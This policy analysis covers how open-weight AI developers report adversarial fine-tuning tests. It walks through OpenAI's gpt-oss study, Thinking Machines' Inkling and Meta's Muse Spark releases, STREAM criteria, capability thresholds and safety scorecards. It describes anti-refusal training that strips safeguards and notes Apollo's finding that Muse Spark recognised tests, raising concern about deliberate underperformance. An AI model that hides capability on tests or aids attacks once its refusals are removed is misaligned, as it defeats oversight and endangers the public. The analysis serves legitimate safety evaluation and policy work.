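Reviewers who sign a nondisclosure agreement may see a developer's drafts and training data. Everyone else, including most raters, has to judge the test from what the developer publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capability, developed after consulting 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its criteria are for benchmark tests in general, but most also apply to tests in which a developer attacks its own model. The list below draws on STREAM and adds the compute used and the domains the test left out.

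| What to publish | What OpenAI published for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| The version tested and how it differs from the release | A near-final copy with "similar" capabilities, but no measure of the difference |
| Scores before the attack, after anti-refusal training and after the full attack | All three |
| Confidence intervals and the number of runs | Intervals, with a mislabelled level in cybersecurity |
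| Human baselines, with the number and background of the experts | Detailed for some biology benchmarks, approximate for Gryphon Free Response, none for cybersecurity |
| Comparison models and how the testers treated them | Yes, including the unequal treatment |
| Domains left out, with reasons | Yes, for self-improvement |
| Compute spent on the attack | No |
| The capability threshold and when the developer set it | No |
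| How the results affected the release decision | The conclusion, but not the weight of each test |

### What a reader needs to interpret a score

If a developer tests an earlier version of the model, McCaslin and colleagues want an estimate of how its ability differs from the released version's. OpenAI could have done this for gpt-oss by running both versions on one difficult public benchmark and publishing the two scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which proposes a reporting framework for AI evaluations, also calls for reporting the test date, reasoning mode, tools and prompting.

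Readers need the scores from each stage because the last version isn't always the strongest. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed the safeguards also made the model somewhat less capable. A rater should use the highest score from any stage as the estimate of the model's maximum capability.

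A confidence interval shows how far a score might move if the testers ran the test again. Wallace and colleagues label their cybersecurity intervals as 95%, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. 95% intervals would be about a fifth wider if the errors followed a bell curve. This matters when the gap between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 is only three points. The researchers also resampled only the model's attempts at each puzzle, so the intervals don't account for chance in the choice of puzzles or in the training run. A developer that trained the model once should say so, since a second run might have produced a model that was better at hacking.

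Human baselines can change how alarming a score looks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports for three leading closed models against STREAM. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

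A test's format can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later gave both models the version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached its ceiling. A developer that fine-tunes a model and sees no gain on a test like the easier version has learned little, so it should say when it has changed a benchmark and how the change might affect the scores.

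Comparisons with other models are easy to overstate in a summary. OpenAI writes in the introduction to its model card that on most evaluations an existing open model nearly matches the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues make a weaker claim, that on most evaluations an open model scores at or near the *released* gpt-oss without browsing. They describe the fine-tuned version as generally the most capable open model they tested. Both claims may be defensible, but only the model card's claim is relevant to what an attacker would gain from the release. Developers should therefore state which version of each model they compared and whether it had tools or extra training.

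### The dispute over "High"

Before the release, METR asked OpenAI to state and justify clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied in its published paper that the decision is "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

METR raised the matter again after reading the paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means recording, before seeing the results, what will count as a positive result. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR does not report OpenAI claiming to have such thresholds for cybersecurity.

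OpenAI's two answers are compatible. Under its Preparedness Framework, as METR notes, benchmark results indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, and people then weigh all the evidence. But readers can't check the conclusion if they don't know the indicative scores or how much judgement can override them. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss crossed two indicative thresholds and OpenAI's staff decided that this didn't matter, the public would see the same sentence as if it had crossed none.

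The published documents contain a few clues about what counts as High. OpenAI writes in the model card that gpt-oss did not meet its indicative thresholds for High on complex protocol debugging, which suggests that this skill was decisive. In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues call the 80th-percentile expert score the "indicator threshold" for TroubleshootingBench. For cybersecurity, a chart caption gives a professional human level of 50% on the hardest hacking puzzles, but the text states that there is no human baseline and extrapolates to 75%. Readers can't tell from these clues how many benchmarks a model would have to pass to count as High.

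Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. It accepts that this is difficult when a developer adds new benchmarks, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but show the numbers to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

A developer that doesn't yet have a threshold could register a rule for setting one. Before recruiting any specialists, OpenAI could have announced that the threshold for any new troubleshooting benchmark would be the 80th-percentile score of at least a dozen of them. Their scores would then determine the threshold, and nobody could adjust it to suit the model.

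### How a late threshold weakens the evidence

Suppose a developer tests models on protocol debugging and could justify setting the threshold at either the median expert's score of 42% or the 80th-percentile expert's 54%. Those two scores are the ProtocolQA baselines, but the rest of this example is invented. The developer tests 100 models that are actually dangerous and 100 that are not, with the following scores.

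| Score | Dangerous models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 42% | 10 | 70 |
| From 42% to 54% | 40 | 25 |
| Above 54% | 50 | 5 |

If the developer fixes the threshold at 42% in advance, 80 models score below it, 70 of them harmless and 10 dangerous. A model reported as "below the expert threshold" is then seven times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. If the developer waits for the scores, it can choose 54% whenever a model scores between the two figures. It can then report 145 models as below the threshold, 95 harmless and 50 dangerous, so a model with that label is less than twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Half of the dangerous models pass, up from a tenth.

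The odds would be just as poor if the developer had fixed the threshold at 54% in advance. A developer who chooses late is in effect always using the laxest threshold it could defend. If it registers the threshold early, outsiders can see that it is lax and object before anyone knows which models will pass. Publishing the raw scores also helps, since readers can apply the 42% threshold themselves.

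The developer has more room to choose when it runs several benchmarks. Suppose a dangerous model has a 70% chance of beating the experts on each of four benchmarks, and the results are independent. The model has a 30% chance of falling short on any one benchmark named in advance, but a 76% chance of falling short on at least one of the four. A developer that decides afterwards which benchmark matters most could therefore find a reassuring result in most cases. OpenAI's o3 fell short of the experts on only one of four biology benchmarks, ProtocolQA. OpenAI may well have decided beforehand that a model had to pass all four, but outsiders have to trust its account of when it did so.

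There is a reasonable case against binding thresholds, since the science is young, benchmarks contain errors, and a fixed rule may force a decision that everyone involved knows to be wrong. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask developers only to publish an *indicative* set of results that would signal a higher level of risk, which the developers could later revise. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers change their interpretation if they acknowledge doing so. Judgement can also make a developer more cautious, as when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without being sure that it was. A rater could accept such caution with little explanation and ask for a detailed one only when a developer uses judgement to excuse a score above its own threshold.

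### What could help an attacker

OpenAI published only an outline of its attack on gpt-oss and kept the fine-tuned weights private. Keeping the weights private seems right, since releasing a finished dangerous model would spare an attacker all the work of making one. The other material a rater might ask for varies widely in how much it would help an attacker.

| Information | Value to an attacker | Reasonable disclosure |
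|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | A finished dangerous model | Secure access for testers at most |
| Specialist training data | Saves work that takes rare expertise | Type, source and rough size in public, details to an outside body |
| Detailed training recipe | Saves failed runs | Kind of method and number of runs in public, the rest to an outside body |
| Test questions | Some, especially with good answers | One example with sensitive parts removed |
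| Scores | Little, though they rank open models by usefulness for harm | Public |
| Compute spent, intervals, baselines, thresholds | Almost none | Public |

The items a rater needs most are mostly at the bottom of the table. Learning that OpenAI treats 54% on ProtocolQA as a warning sign would not bring an attacker any closer to making a weapon. There is a slightly better case for keeping the ranking of open models secret, because an attacker could use it to choose which one to download, but OpenAI has already published it.

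Secrecy about thresholds makes more sense for governments than for developers. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber capability and to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If developers don't know the test, they can't train a model to score just below the threshold. This reason doesn't apply when a developer sets its own threshold, because the developer has the incentive to stay below it and already knows what it is, so secrecy only hides it from outsiders.

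For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend confidential disclosure. The developer omits the detail from its public report, gives it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. They don't mark a developer down for an omission handled this way. Reed and colleagues suggest the same route for methods that a developer wants to protect from competitors. The statement is only useful if the outside body describes what it examined. A rater can learn more about the attack from "We reviewed the training data and found no examples of protocols for growing viruses" than from "we are satisfied with the data", which mostly conveys the reviewer's opinion.

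OpenAI could have taken this route for gpt-oss. It showed METR details of its fine-tuning data, some of the most sensitive information in the study, but not the thresholds. Fear of helping attackers can't easily explain that choice. OpenAI may not have wanted outsiders to hold it to specific numbers, or the thresholds may have been less definite than the term "pre-registered" suggests. A rater can't tell which, and should give no credit for thresholds that no outsider has confirmed.

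### Adapting STREAM to fine-tuning tests

McCaslin and colleagues' scoring system for STREAM gives a developer one point for each criterion on which it reports everything important, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Reed and colleagues chose the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria Reed and colleagues counted, all three reports failed to meet the same seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating concretely what evidence would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions.

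These marks are a little harsh, since all three reports came out before the standard did. Reed and colleagues overlap with the group that wrote STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. Still, leaving out elicitation details would do more harm in a fine-tuning test, where the whole result depends on how well the developer attacked the model.

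STREAM would need a few additions for this purpose. For full credit, a developer has to describe its fine-tuning data and state limits on resources such as the time or tokens the model may use to answer. It doesn't have to report how much compute it used to train the model for the test, how many training runs it did, or whether it also fine-tuned the comparison models.

STREAM also measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a weak attack, so a rater should score disclosure separately from the attack. The standard's requirement that the information appear in a single document is also worth keeping. OpenAI split its account of gpt-oss between a paper and a model card, which disagree in places.

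The criterion that best suits open weights is a forecast of future capability. McCaslin and colleagues ask every developer to predict how much its model might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months if it plans to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues don't estimate when better training methods might bring gpt-oss closer to High. A dated forecast would give governments and laboratories some time to prepare, and outsiders could check it by repeating the attack a year later.

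## What have other open-weight developers reported?

Very few developers have published an adversarial fine-tuning test that a rater could check. In the journal version of their paper (March 2026), Casper and colleagues knew of none apart from OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. At least one other developer has now reported one, but most of the main open releases of 2026 seem to have no public account of such a test.

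### Safety reporting in 2025

For their survey, Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a foundation model in 2025, and chose each one's most downloaded model as of 15 October that year. They recorded how much each developer had written about five kinds of safeguard, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper.

| Safeguard | Developers that mentioned it, out of ten |
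|---|---|
| Removing or selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 (OpenAI, for gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tools for tracing copies of the model | 0 |

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Nvidia and Z.AI were among the nine developers that did not mention tampering tests. The developers of six image and video generators that Casper and colleagues also checked did not mention them either. Other researchers had linked most of these generators to deepfakes. Some of the six mentions of training data concern later safety training rather than pretraining data, where filtering may do more to resist tampering.

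Casper and colleagues warn that the table is not a scorecard, since they counted how much developers wrote and did not judge the quality of the work. They also chose models by downloads, which brought in Llada-8B, a model with only eight billion parameters, and left out Kimi K2, one of the strongest rivals in OpenAI's comparison. A rater worried about catastrophic misuse would choose models by capability.

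Casper and colleagues offer three explanations for the gaps. Developers may not use these safeguards, may use them without saying so, or may lack methods that work. The third explanation is hard to accept for tampering tests after August 2025, because OpenAI had by then shown that a developer could run one and publish the results. A rater can tell the other two apart only by asking the developer. Outsiders can't always run the tests themselves, because some large open-weight developers impose legal or technical obstacles to good-faith safety testing.

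### Inkling, a second reported test

Thinking Machines also describes a pre-release test in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a company post about its open-weight language models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained "helpful-only" versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons skills. It reports that these versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

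Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only anti-refusal training, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be more capable. In biology, the extra training may make only a modest difference, because OpenAI got most of its gains from removing refusals and adding a browser. Thinking Machines doesn't say in the post whether its fine-tuned models could browse. In cybersecurity, anti-refusal training could reveal almost nothing. gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and if Inkling behaves the same way, the fine-tuned version would score about the same as the released one, even if a skilled attacker could teach it much more.

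In its post, Thinking Machines gives no scores, training costs or number of runs, and it does not name the open models it used for comparison. Inkling's model card may fill some of these gaps. The company mainly concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and readers can't judge this without knowing which models it meant.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, tried to draw out CBRN and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested more ordinary misuse and the treatment of vulnerable users. It is unclear from the post whether any of them fine-tuned Inkling, tested the helpful-only versions or reviewed the method. Thinking Machines could have arranged fine-tuning tests through Tinker, its service that lets customers fine-tune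 models without downloading the weights. FAR.AI could then have attacked Inkling while the company could still cancel the release.

Thinking Machines reasons about risk better than it reports on it. The company accepts that a model can add danger without being more capable than its rivals, and says it considered whether Inkling's easy customisation or its ability to handle images and audio would make existing dangerous skills easier to use. It gives no measurements for this either. It plans to publish a fuller framework with criteria for widening access and for stopping, which would give raters firmer standards to judge it against.

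### Releases since gpt-oss

The table below lists gpt-oss and the main open releases since. "None found" is weak evidence that no test was run, because a developer may have run one without publishing it, or described it in an appendix that is easy to miss. The entries in the last row are the least reliable, and a rater should check each model card and ask the developer before relying on them.

| Release | Test after fine-tuning | Budget | Outside review | Results published |
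|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Compliance and skill, in biology and cybersecurity | Seven figures assumed, actual spending not given | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | Paper and model card with scores |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | No new worst-case test; OpenAI relied on the gpt-oss study | Not applicable | None found for the new models | Earlier results only |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | Compliance only, then CBRN and hacking tests | None found | Four outside testers, but no review of the fine-tuning found | Summary without scores |
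| Code World Model (Meta) | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | None found | None found | None found | None found; full evaluation report promised |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | None found | None found | UK AISI and CAISI tested cyber skill, with no fine-tuning found | None found |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI), DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi), Mistral Large 4, Gemma 4 (Google), Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | None found | None found | None found | None found |

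GLM-5.3 is the most awkward gap in reporting, because Z.AI helped write the framework in which Tse and colleagues call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before open release. Z.AI's report on the earlier GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards in Casper and colleagues' survey. However, the framework is recent, and its acknowledgements include participants in a workshop at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, so Z.AI's next release will be a fairer test of whether the company follows it.

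Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The news site Forkast reports that in an evaluation the model helped with exploit development and offensive hacking without objecting. Evaluators can see most of what a model can do when it rarely refuses such requests, so the government institutes' tests of K3 probably measured its existing hacking skill more accurately than similar tests of a more guarded model would have. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, which limits who can run it and, even more, who can train it.

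### Why Meta's April assessment ruled out an open release

Meta is the most informative case after OpenAI because it published a risk assessment of a closed model and then released the weights of a later version within six months.

The first version, Muse Spark, runs Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, assesses the model under the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The framework allows Meta to release a "high risk" model only if it has put safeguards in place and shown that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta tested Muse Spark before applying safeguards and could not rule out that public access would materially contribute to the chemical and biological threats the framework describes, so it treated the model as high risk.

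Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous chemistry and biology requests, set up ways to detect and deter users who keep making them, and began monitoring for potential attackers over longer periods. With these safeguards in place, it judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI.

The model's refusals are the only safeguard that could go with a downloaded copy, and an attacker can train them away cheaply. Meta reports refusal rates of 98.0% on a set of biology prompts and 99.4% on chemical agents, but it tested the deployed system, so these rates may overstate how often the model would refuse on its own. If the framework's rule about remaining risk applies to open weights in the same way, it should count only safeguards that survive an attack. By that standard, releasing Muse Spark's weights in April would have made a high-risk model public.

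Meta does not seem to have explained the April decision in those terms. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Meta has since also kept a newer model, Muse Wonder, closed. The chemical and biological finding was reason enough to withhold the weights, but competition may also have been a factor.

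The April assessment was also not an adversarial fine-tuning test. Meta reports capability scores for the model "as-is", so its testers probably did no training to add dangerous skills. The assessment's high-risk finding is therefore more like a lower bound, and a well-funded attacker might have increased the model's dangerous capabilities further.

Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower even before fully counting its safeguards. The model solved 65.4% of Cybench's hacking puzzles on a single attempt, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, and it completed none of ten multi-step scenarios on another benchmark. Meta also counted its monitoring for cyber misuse as extra protection, which would be lost in an open release. But the main reason for the rating was the model's weak hacking skill, which would still apply unless training or later updates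 improved it.

According to the report, Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. A model that recognises a test could hold back, which would make its scores less trustworthy. Meta investigated and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. It found insufficient evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. Fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks would have been a useful further check, because training that rewards success should bring out a skill the model was holding back.

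### What Meta reported in October

Meta first offered outside developers paid API access to Muse Spark 1.1, which it reported performed better than the original Muse Spark across a range of benchmarks. In August it released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence. TechCentral.ie describes Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter version derived from Muse Spark. On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

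Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model "additional safety post-training" because open weights carry their own risks. It reports strong safeguards in the categories it measured and says the model met its framework's thresholds for release. Meta refers readers to the model card for details and promises a full evaluation report "soon", which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. The announcement does not mention any test after fine-tuning.

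Extra post-training is weak protection for an open model, since a little fine-tuning can usually undo it. Meta made further training easy by releasing Muse Spark 1.2 with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's announcement, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Most people will use these tools for harmless projects, but OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss also relied on reinforcement learning.

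Muse Spark Open is also unusually easy to run for its size. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta says it fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Cost is therefore a much weaker barrier to running it than to running the largest open models. Fine-tuning it would take far more hardware, but someone with two of these expensive desktops could run a version whose refusals a capable team had already removed.

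Meta has yet to explain publicly how a model it considered high risk in April, before safeguards, led to one it could release openly in October. There are several possibilities:

- Meta may have made the open version weaker in chemistry and biology, for example by filtering its training data. It mentions nothing of the kind in the announcement, and the improvements in version 1.1 point the other way.
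- It may have decided that similar open models were already available, so one more would add little. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses this argument for an earlier open-weight coding model, which the company released after finding no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem.
- Its thresholds may have changed. In April Meta applied its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, while in October it referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The new name may be no more than a new name, but a rater would need to compare the two texts.
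- It may have counted the new refusals as a safeguard that lowers the remaining risk, as it did for the hosted model. For open weights that would be a serious mistake.

It would help a great deal in choosing between these explanations if Meta removed Muse Spark Open's refusals and ran the model on the chemical and biological tests it used in April. If the scores fell well below Muse Spark's, the model would really be less dangerous. If they were about the same, Meta would have to justify the release with the argument from existing models or with different thresholds, and could be asked to defend that choice publicly. Anti-refusal training is cheap by Meta's standards, and the company already has the tests.

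Meta promised this sort of openness in a post about its updated framework, where it said it would use its Safety & Preparedness Reports to explain its deployment decisions and disclose where its evaluations had fallen short. It published detailed reports for earlier versions of Muse Spark, so it may well publish one for Muse Spark Open. The timing matters more for an open model, though. If a reader finds a mistake in the report on a hosted model, Meta can still restrict access, but it can't take back the copies of Muse Spark Open that people have been downloading since 15 October.

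Muse Glimmer raises a smaller version of the same question. Dombrowski and colleagues found that scores on hazardous-knowledge questions rose with model size, so Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, probably contains less biological knowledge than the much larger model it came from. That is only a guess, and a quick anti-refusal test would settle much of it.

### How close open models are to dangerous levels

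Missing tests would matter less if open models were far from dangerous levels of skill. Casper and colleagues say open models lag leading closed models by 6 to 12 months, citing a 2024 study by Ben Cottier of the research organisation Epoch AI and a 2025 report by Maslej and colleagues. Applying that lag to three closed models whose developers had reported serious capabilities gives rough dates for when open models might reach similar skill.

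| Closed model | What its developer reported | Similar open models after 6–12 months |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI began treating it as High in biology in July 2025 | January to July 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, in February 2026 | August 2026 to February 2027 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities | October 2026 to April 2027 |

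These dates could easily be wrong by months. The estimates are old for such a fast-moving field, and an average lag across general skills may not hold for biology or hacking. OpenAI's labels are also partly precautionary, so an open model that caught up with ChatGPT Agent would not necessarily be able to help a novice make a weapon. The dates also compare models as released, and an attacker with a good dataset could close part of the gap by fine-tuning.

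Meta's April report gives more direct evidence about biology and chemistry. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of "bottlenecks", the difficult steps that someone must complete to cause harm.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
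| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

On two of the three tests, model A, which anyone could presumably download, matched or beat a model that Meta considered high risk. This doesn't establish that model A was high risk, because Meta also relied on tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, for which its summary gives no open-model scores. The six-point lead in biology may also be noise. The zeros for models B and C may not mean much either, since Meta's summary doesn't show whether they failed the chemistry questions or declined to answer.

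Even so, the result weakens the argument developers most often use for open releases, that a new model adds little risk beyond existing open models. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines for Inkling and Meta for Code World Model. If the best existing open model is already close to what one developer calls high risk, a new model can be no worse than its rivals and still be dangerous. A developer making this argument in late 2026 would need to fine-tune both its own model and the existing ones, then show where the existing models stand against its own threshold.

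Cybersecurity probably leaves a little more room. Kimi K3 trailed the leading US closed models in the government institutes' tests, though a rater can't tell from a ranking how many months behind it is. Muse Spark was also well behind its closed rivals in April. But Meta built Muse Spark Open for long coding tasks and multi-step work with software tools, and poor tool use explained much of gpt-oss's weakness in OpenAI's hacking tests. So a rater can't assume that a cyber result from August 2025 applies to an open model released in October 2026.

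## What do existing ratings, codes and frameworks already ask for?

Few existing ratings or rules would have penalised a developer for publishing open weights without a fine-tuning test. One well-known scorecard has an indicator about fine-tuning, but it concerns whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. The European code for general-purpose AI lists fine-tuning only as an example of good elicitation. Tse and colleagues call an adversarial fine-tuning test necessary but omit most of the detail a rater would need to judge one.

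### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In it, seven independent experts grade nine AI companies using 37 indicators in six domains. Four of the indicators relate to adversarial fine-tuning.

| Indicator | Wording | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations | "how transparently companies disclose and share their elicitation strategy" | Testing after an attack, if the company describes it |
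| Independent Review of Safety Evaluations | Whether outside experts "independently verify and critique" the evaluations | Outside review of the method |
| Pre-deployment External Safety Testing | "meaningful access to test a model's safety before public release" | Outside testing |
| Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning | "protections that prevent fine-tuning from disabling important safety mechanisms or filters" | Resistance to an attack |

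The fuller definition of elicitation names fine-tuning next to extra computing power, scaffolds, tools and prompts. No indicator deals with open weights as such.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has barely covered gpt-oss. The July 2025 edition came out before the model did. Staff collected evidence for the next edition (2025) until 8 November 2025, three months after OpenAI published its fine-tuning study. But the experts assess risk testing on each company's flagship model, which for OpenAI was GPT-5 in that edition and GPT-5.5 in the July 2026 edition. Neither of those editions mentions gpt-oss in its highlights or recommendations for OpenAI, so the study probably had little effect on the company's grades.

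The same rule excludes other open releases. The panel judged Google on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any testing of the open Gemma models did not count. It judged Meta on Muse Spark, whose weights were private when the evidence closed on 3 June 2026. A company can therefore publish an untested open model without affecting its risk-assessment grade, as long as its best model is closed. The nine companies also do not include Moonshot AI or Thinking Machines, the other developer known to have run a fine-tuning test.

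Developers whose flagship models are open score poorly. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment in July 2026. The evidence tables record almost nothing from them about dangerous capabilities. Z.ai had reported a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it as a measure of the model's quality, not its risk. The recommendations for these companies cover safety frameworks, whistleblowing and benchmark scores, among other things, but none includes a fine-tuning test. A company could follow all of them and still release its next model without trying to attack it.

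Even among the leaders, the panel mostly credits testing of the easier half of an attack. The Future of Life Institute describes the leaders' elicitation as tests on helpful-only versions and work on scaffolding. The evidence table for Meta also lists chemical and biological tests on a helpful-only version of Muse Spark. These tests used no external tools, so the result is a lower bound. Meta therefore had a helpful-only version of Muse Spark, its closed model, in April and could presumably have made one of Muse Spark Open before releasing it in October.

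### Testing, resisting and withholding

An open-weight developer may score well on the elicitation indicator but badly on the one for fine-tuning safeguards. OpenAI's study is good evidence of elicitation, but it also shows that a little training cut gpt-oss's refusals to nearly 0%. An expert who applied the safeguards indicator strictly would give OpenAI a lower score for a weakness OpenAI itself documented. A developer that ran no test would provide no such evidence, although any expert who knows the research would assume the same weakness.

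A closed model with no fine-tuning service scores well on the safeguards indicator without any testing, since customers can't change its weights. The indicator makes more sense for closed models that customers can fine-tune. An open-weight developer could score well only with the durable protections that researchers have largely failed to build. Filtering the pretraining data is the most promising exception, but it limits what a model knows, while the indicator's wording covers "safety mechanisms or filters".

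The panel has also encouraged companies to keep weights private. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". By July 2026 the institute had dropped that advice, Meta's flagship model was closed, and Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth. Closing the model may have contributed to the rise, but the grades don't show that it did. Meta's risk-assessment grade rose from D to D+, while its grade for current harms, the domain that includes fine-tuning safeguards, fell from D+ to D-.

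Withholding the weights is the surest protection against tampering, but a scorecard that rewarded only withholding them would give a carefully tested open release the same score as an untested one.

It is hard to tell how much the safeguards indicator counts, because the experts give one grade for a whole domain and may weigh its indicators as they like. In July 2026 the current-harms domain had nine indicators, and the published summary covers benchmark scores, real-world incidents and military use but not fine-tuning. Z.ai, which publishes its GLM models, got a C- in that domain, one step below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. If the experts had given fine-tuning much weight, the gap would probably have been wider.

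The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so raising one domain from C+ to B would add only about 0.12 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. A single fine-tuning test is unlikely to raise a domain that far. Developers therefore have little reason to spend a large sum on such a test.

### How the index treats outside reviewers

The index is more useful on the independence of outside reviewers. Its 2026 survey asks each company to state its outside evaluators' financial and governance ties to it and their commercial dependence on it. The panel concluded that almost no company had secured a truly independent review, and criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying some of their testers. It also faulted other companies for saying too little about whether evaluators were free to publish.

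In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai, an open-weight developer, with letting outside evaluators publish safety results without censorship. METR, by contrast, had to submit its account of the gpt-oss review for OpenAI's approval. A rater could reuse these survey questions almost unchanged, but would need to add one about access for open-weight models. An evaluator who is free to publish but can only send prompts to a model learns little about what fine-tuning would do to it.

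### Ratings of policies

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how the companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the process. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings for one of its domains. As the institute summarises them, none requires a test after fine-tuning. They measure policy, so a company could score well for a detailed promise to test its models and then release one untested. A company with no framework would also get no credit for attacking its own model.

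The headings could still support a fine-tuning criterion. Risk analysis covers whether a company has turned its tolerance for risk into "concrete, measurable thresholds", and an adversarial test score means little without one. Risk treatment covers containment and safeguards, and a rater could ask which of these would still work after someone downloaded the weights.

AILabWatch.org and AISafetyClaims.org, both run by Zach Stein-Perlman, also examine how companies handle catastrophic risks. According to the institute, both were last updated in September 2025, so neither covers the open releases of 2026.

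### The European code

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Tse and colleagues note that its provisions on evaluation, adversarial testing and incident reporting also apply to open models that pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models.

The provision closest to adversarial fine-tuning is Appendix 3.2 of the safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation, and match "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and the model's expected use. Fine-tuning is one of the examples, along with tools, scaffolding, prompts and extra computing power.

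The provision doesn't mention weights, but its words about misuse actors require more of open models than of closed ones. Someone attacking a hosted model without a fine-tuning service has only prompts and tools, so a test limited to those may match that attacker, but someone who downloads a model can also retrain it. On a natural reading, a signatory that publishes weights has to fine-tune the model for harm when testing it, to match its likely attackers.

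A developer could object to this reading because fine-tuning is only one example in a list, and it would take a ruling from regulators or a clearer text to settle the point. It could also argue that its likely misusers are novices who won't retrain anything, but this argument is weaker, because a novice can download a version that someone more skilled has already modified.

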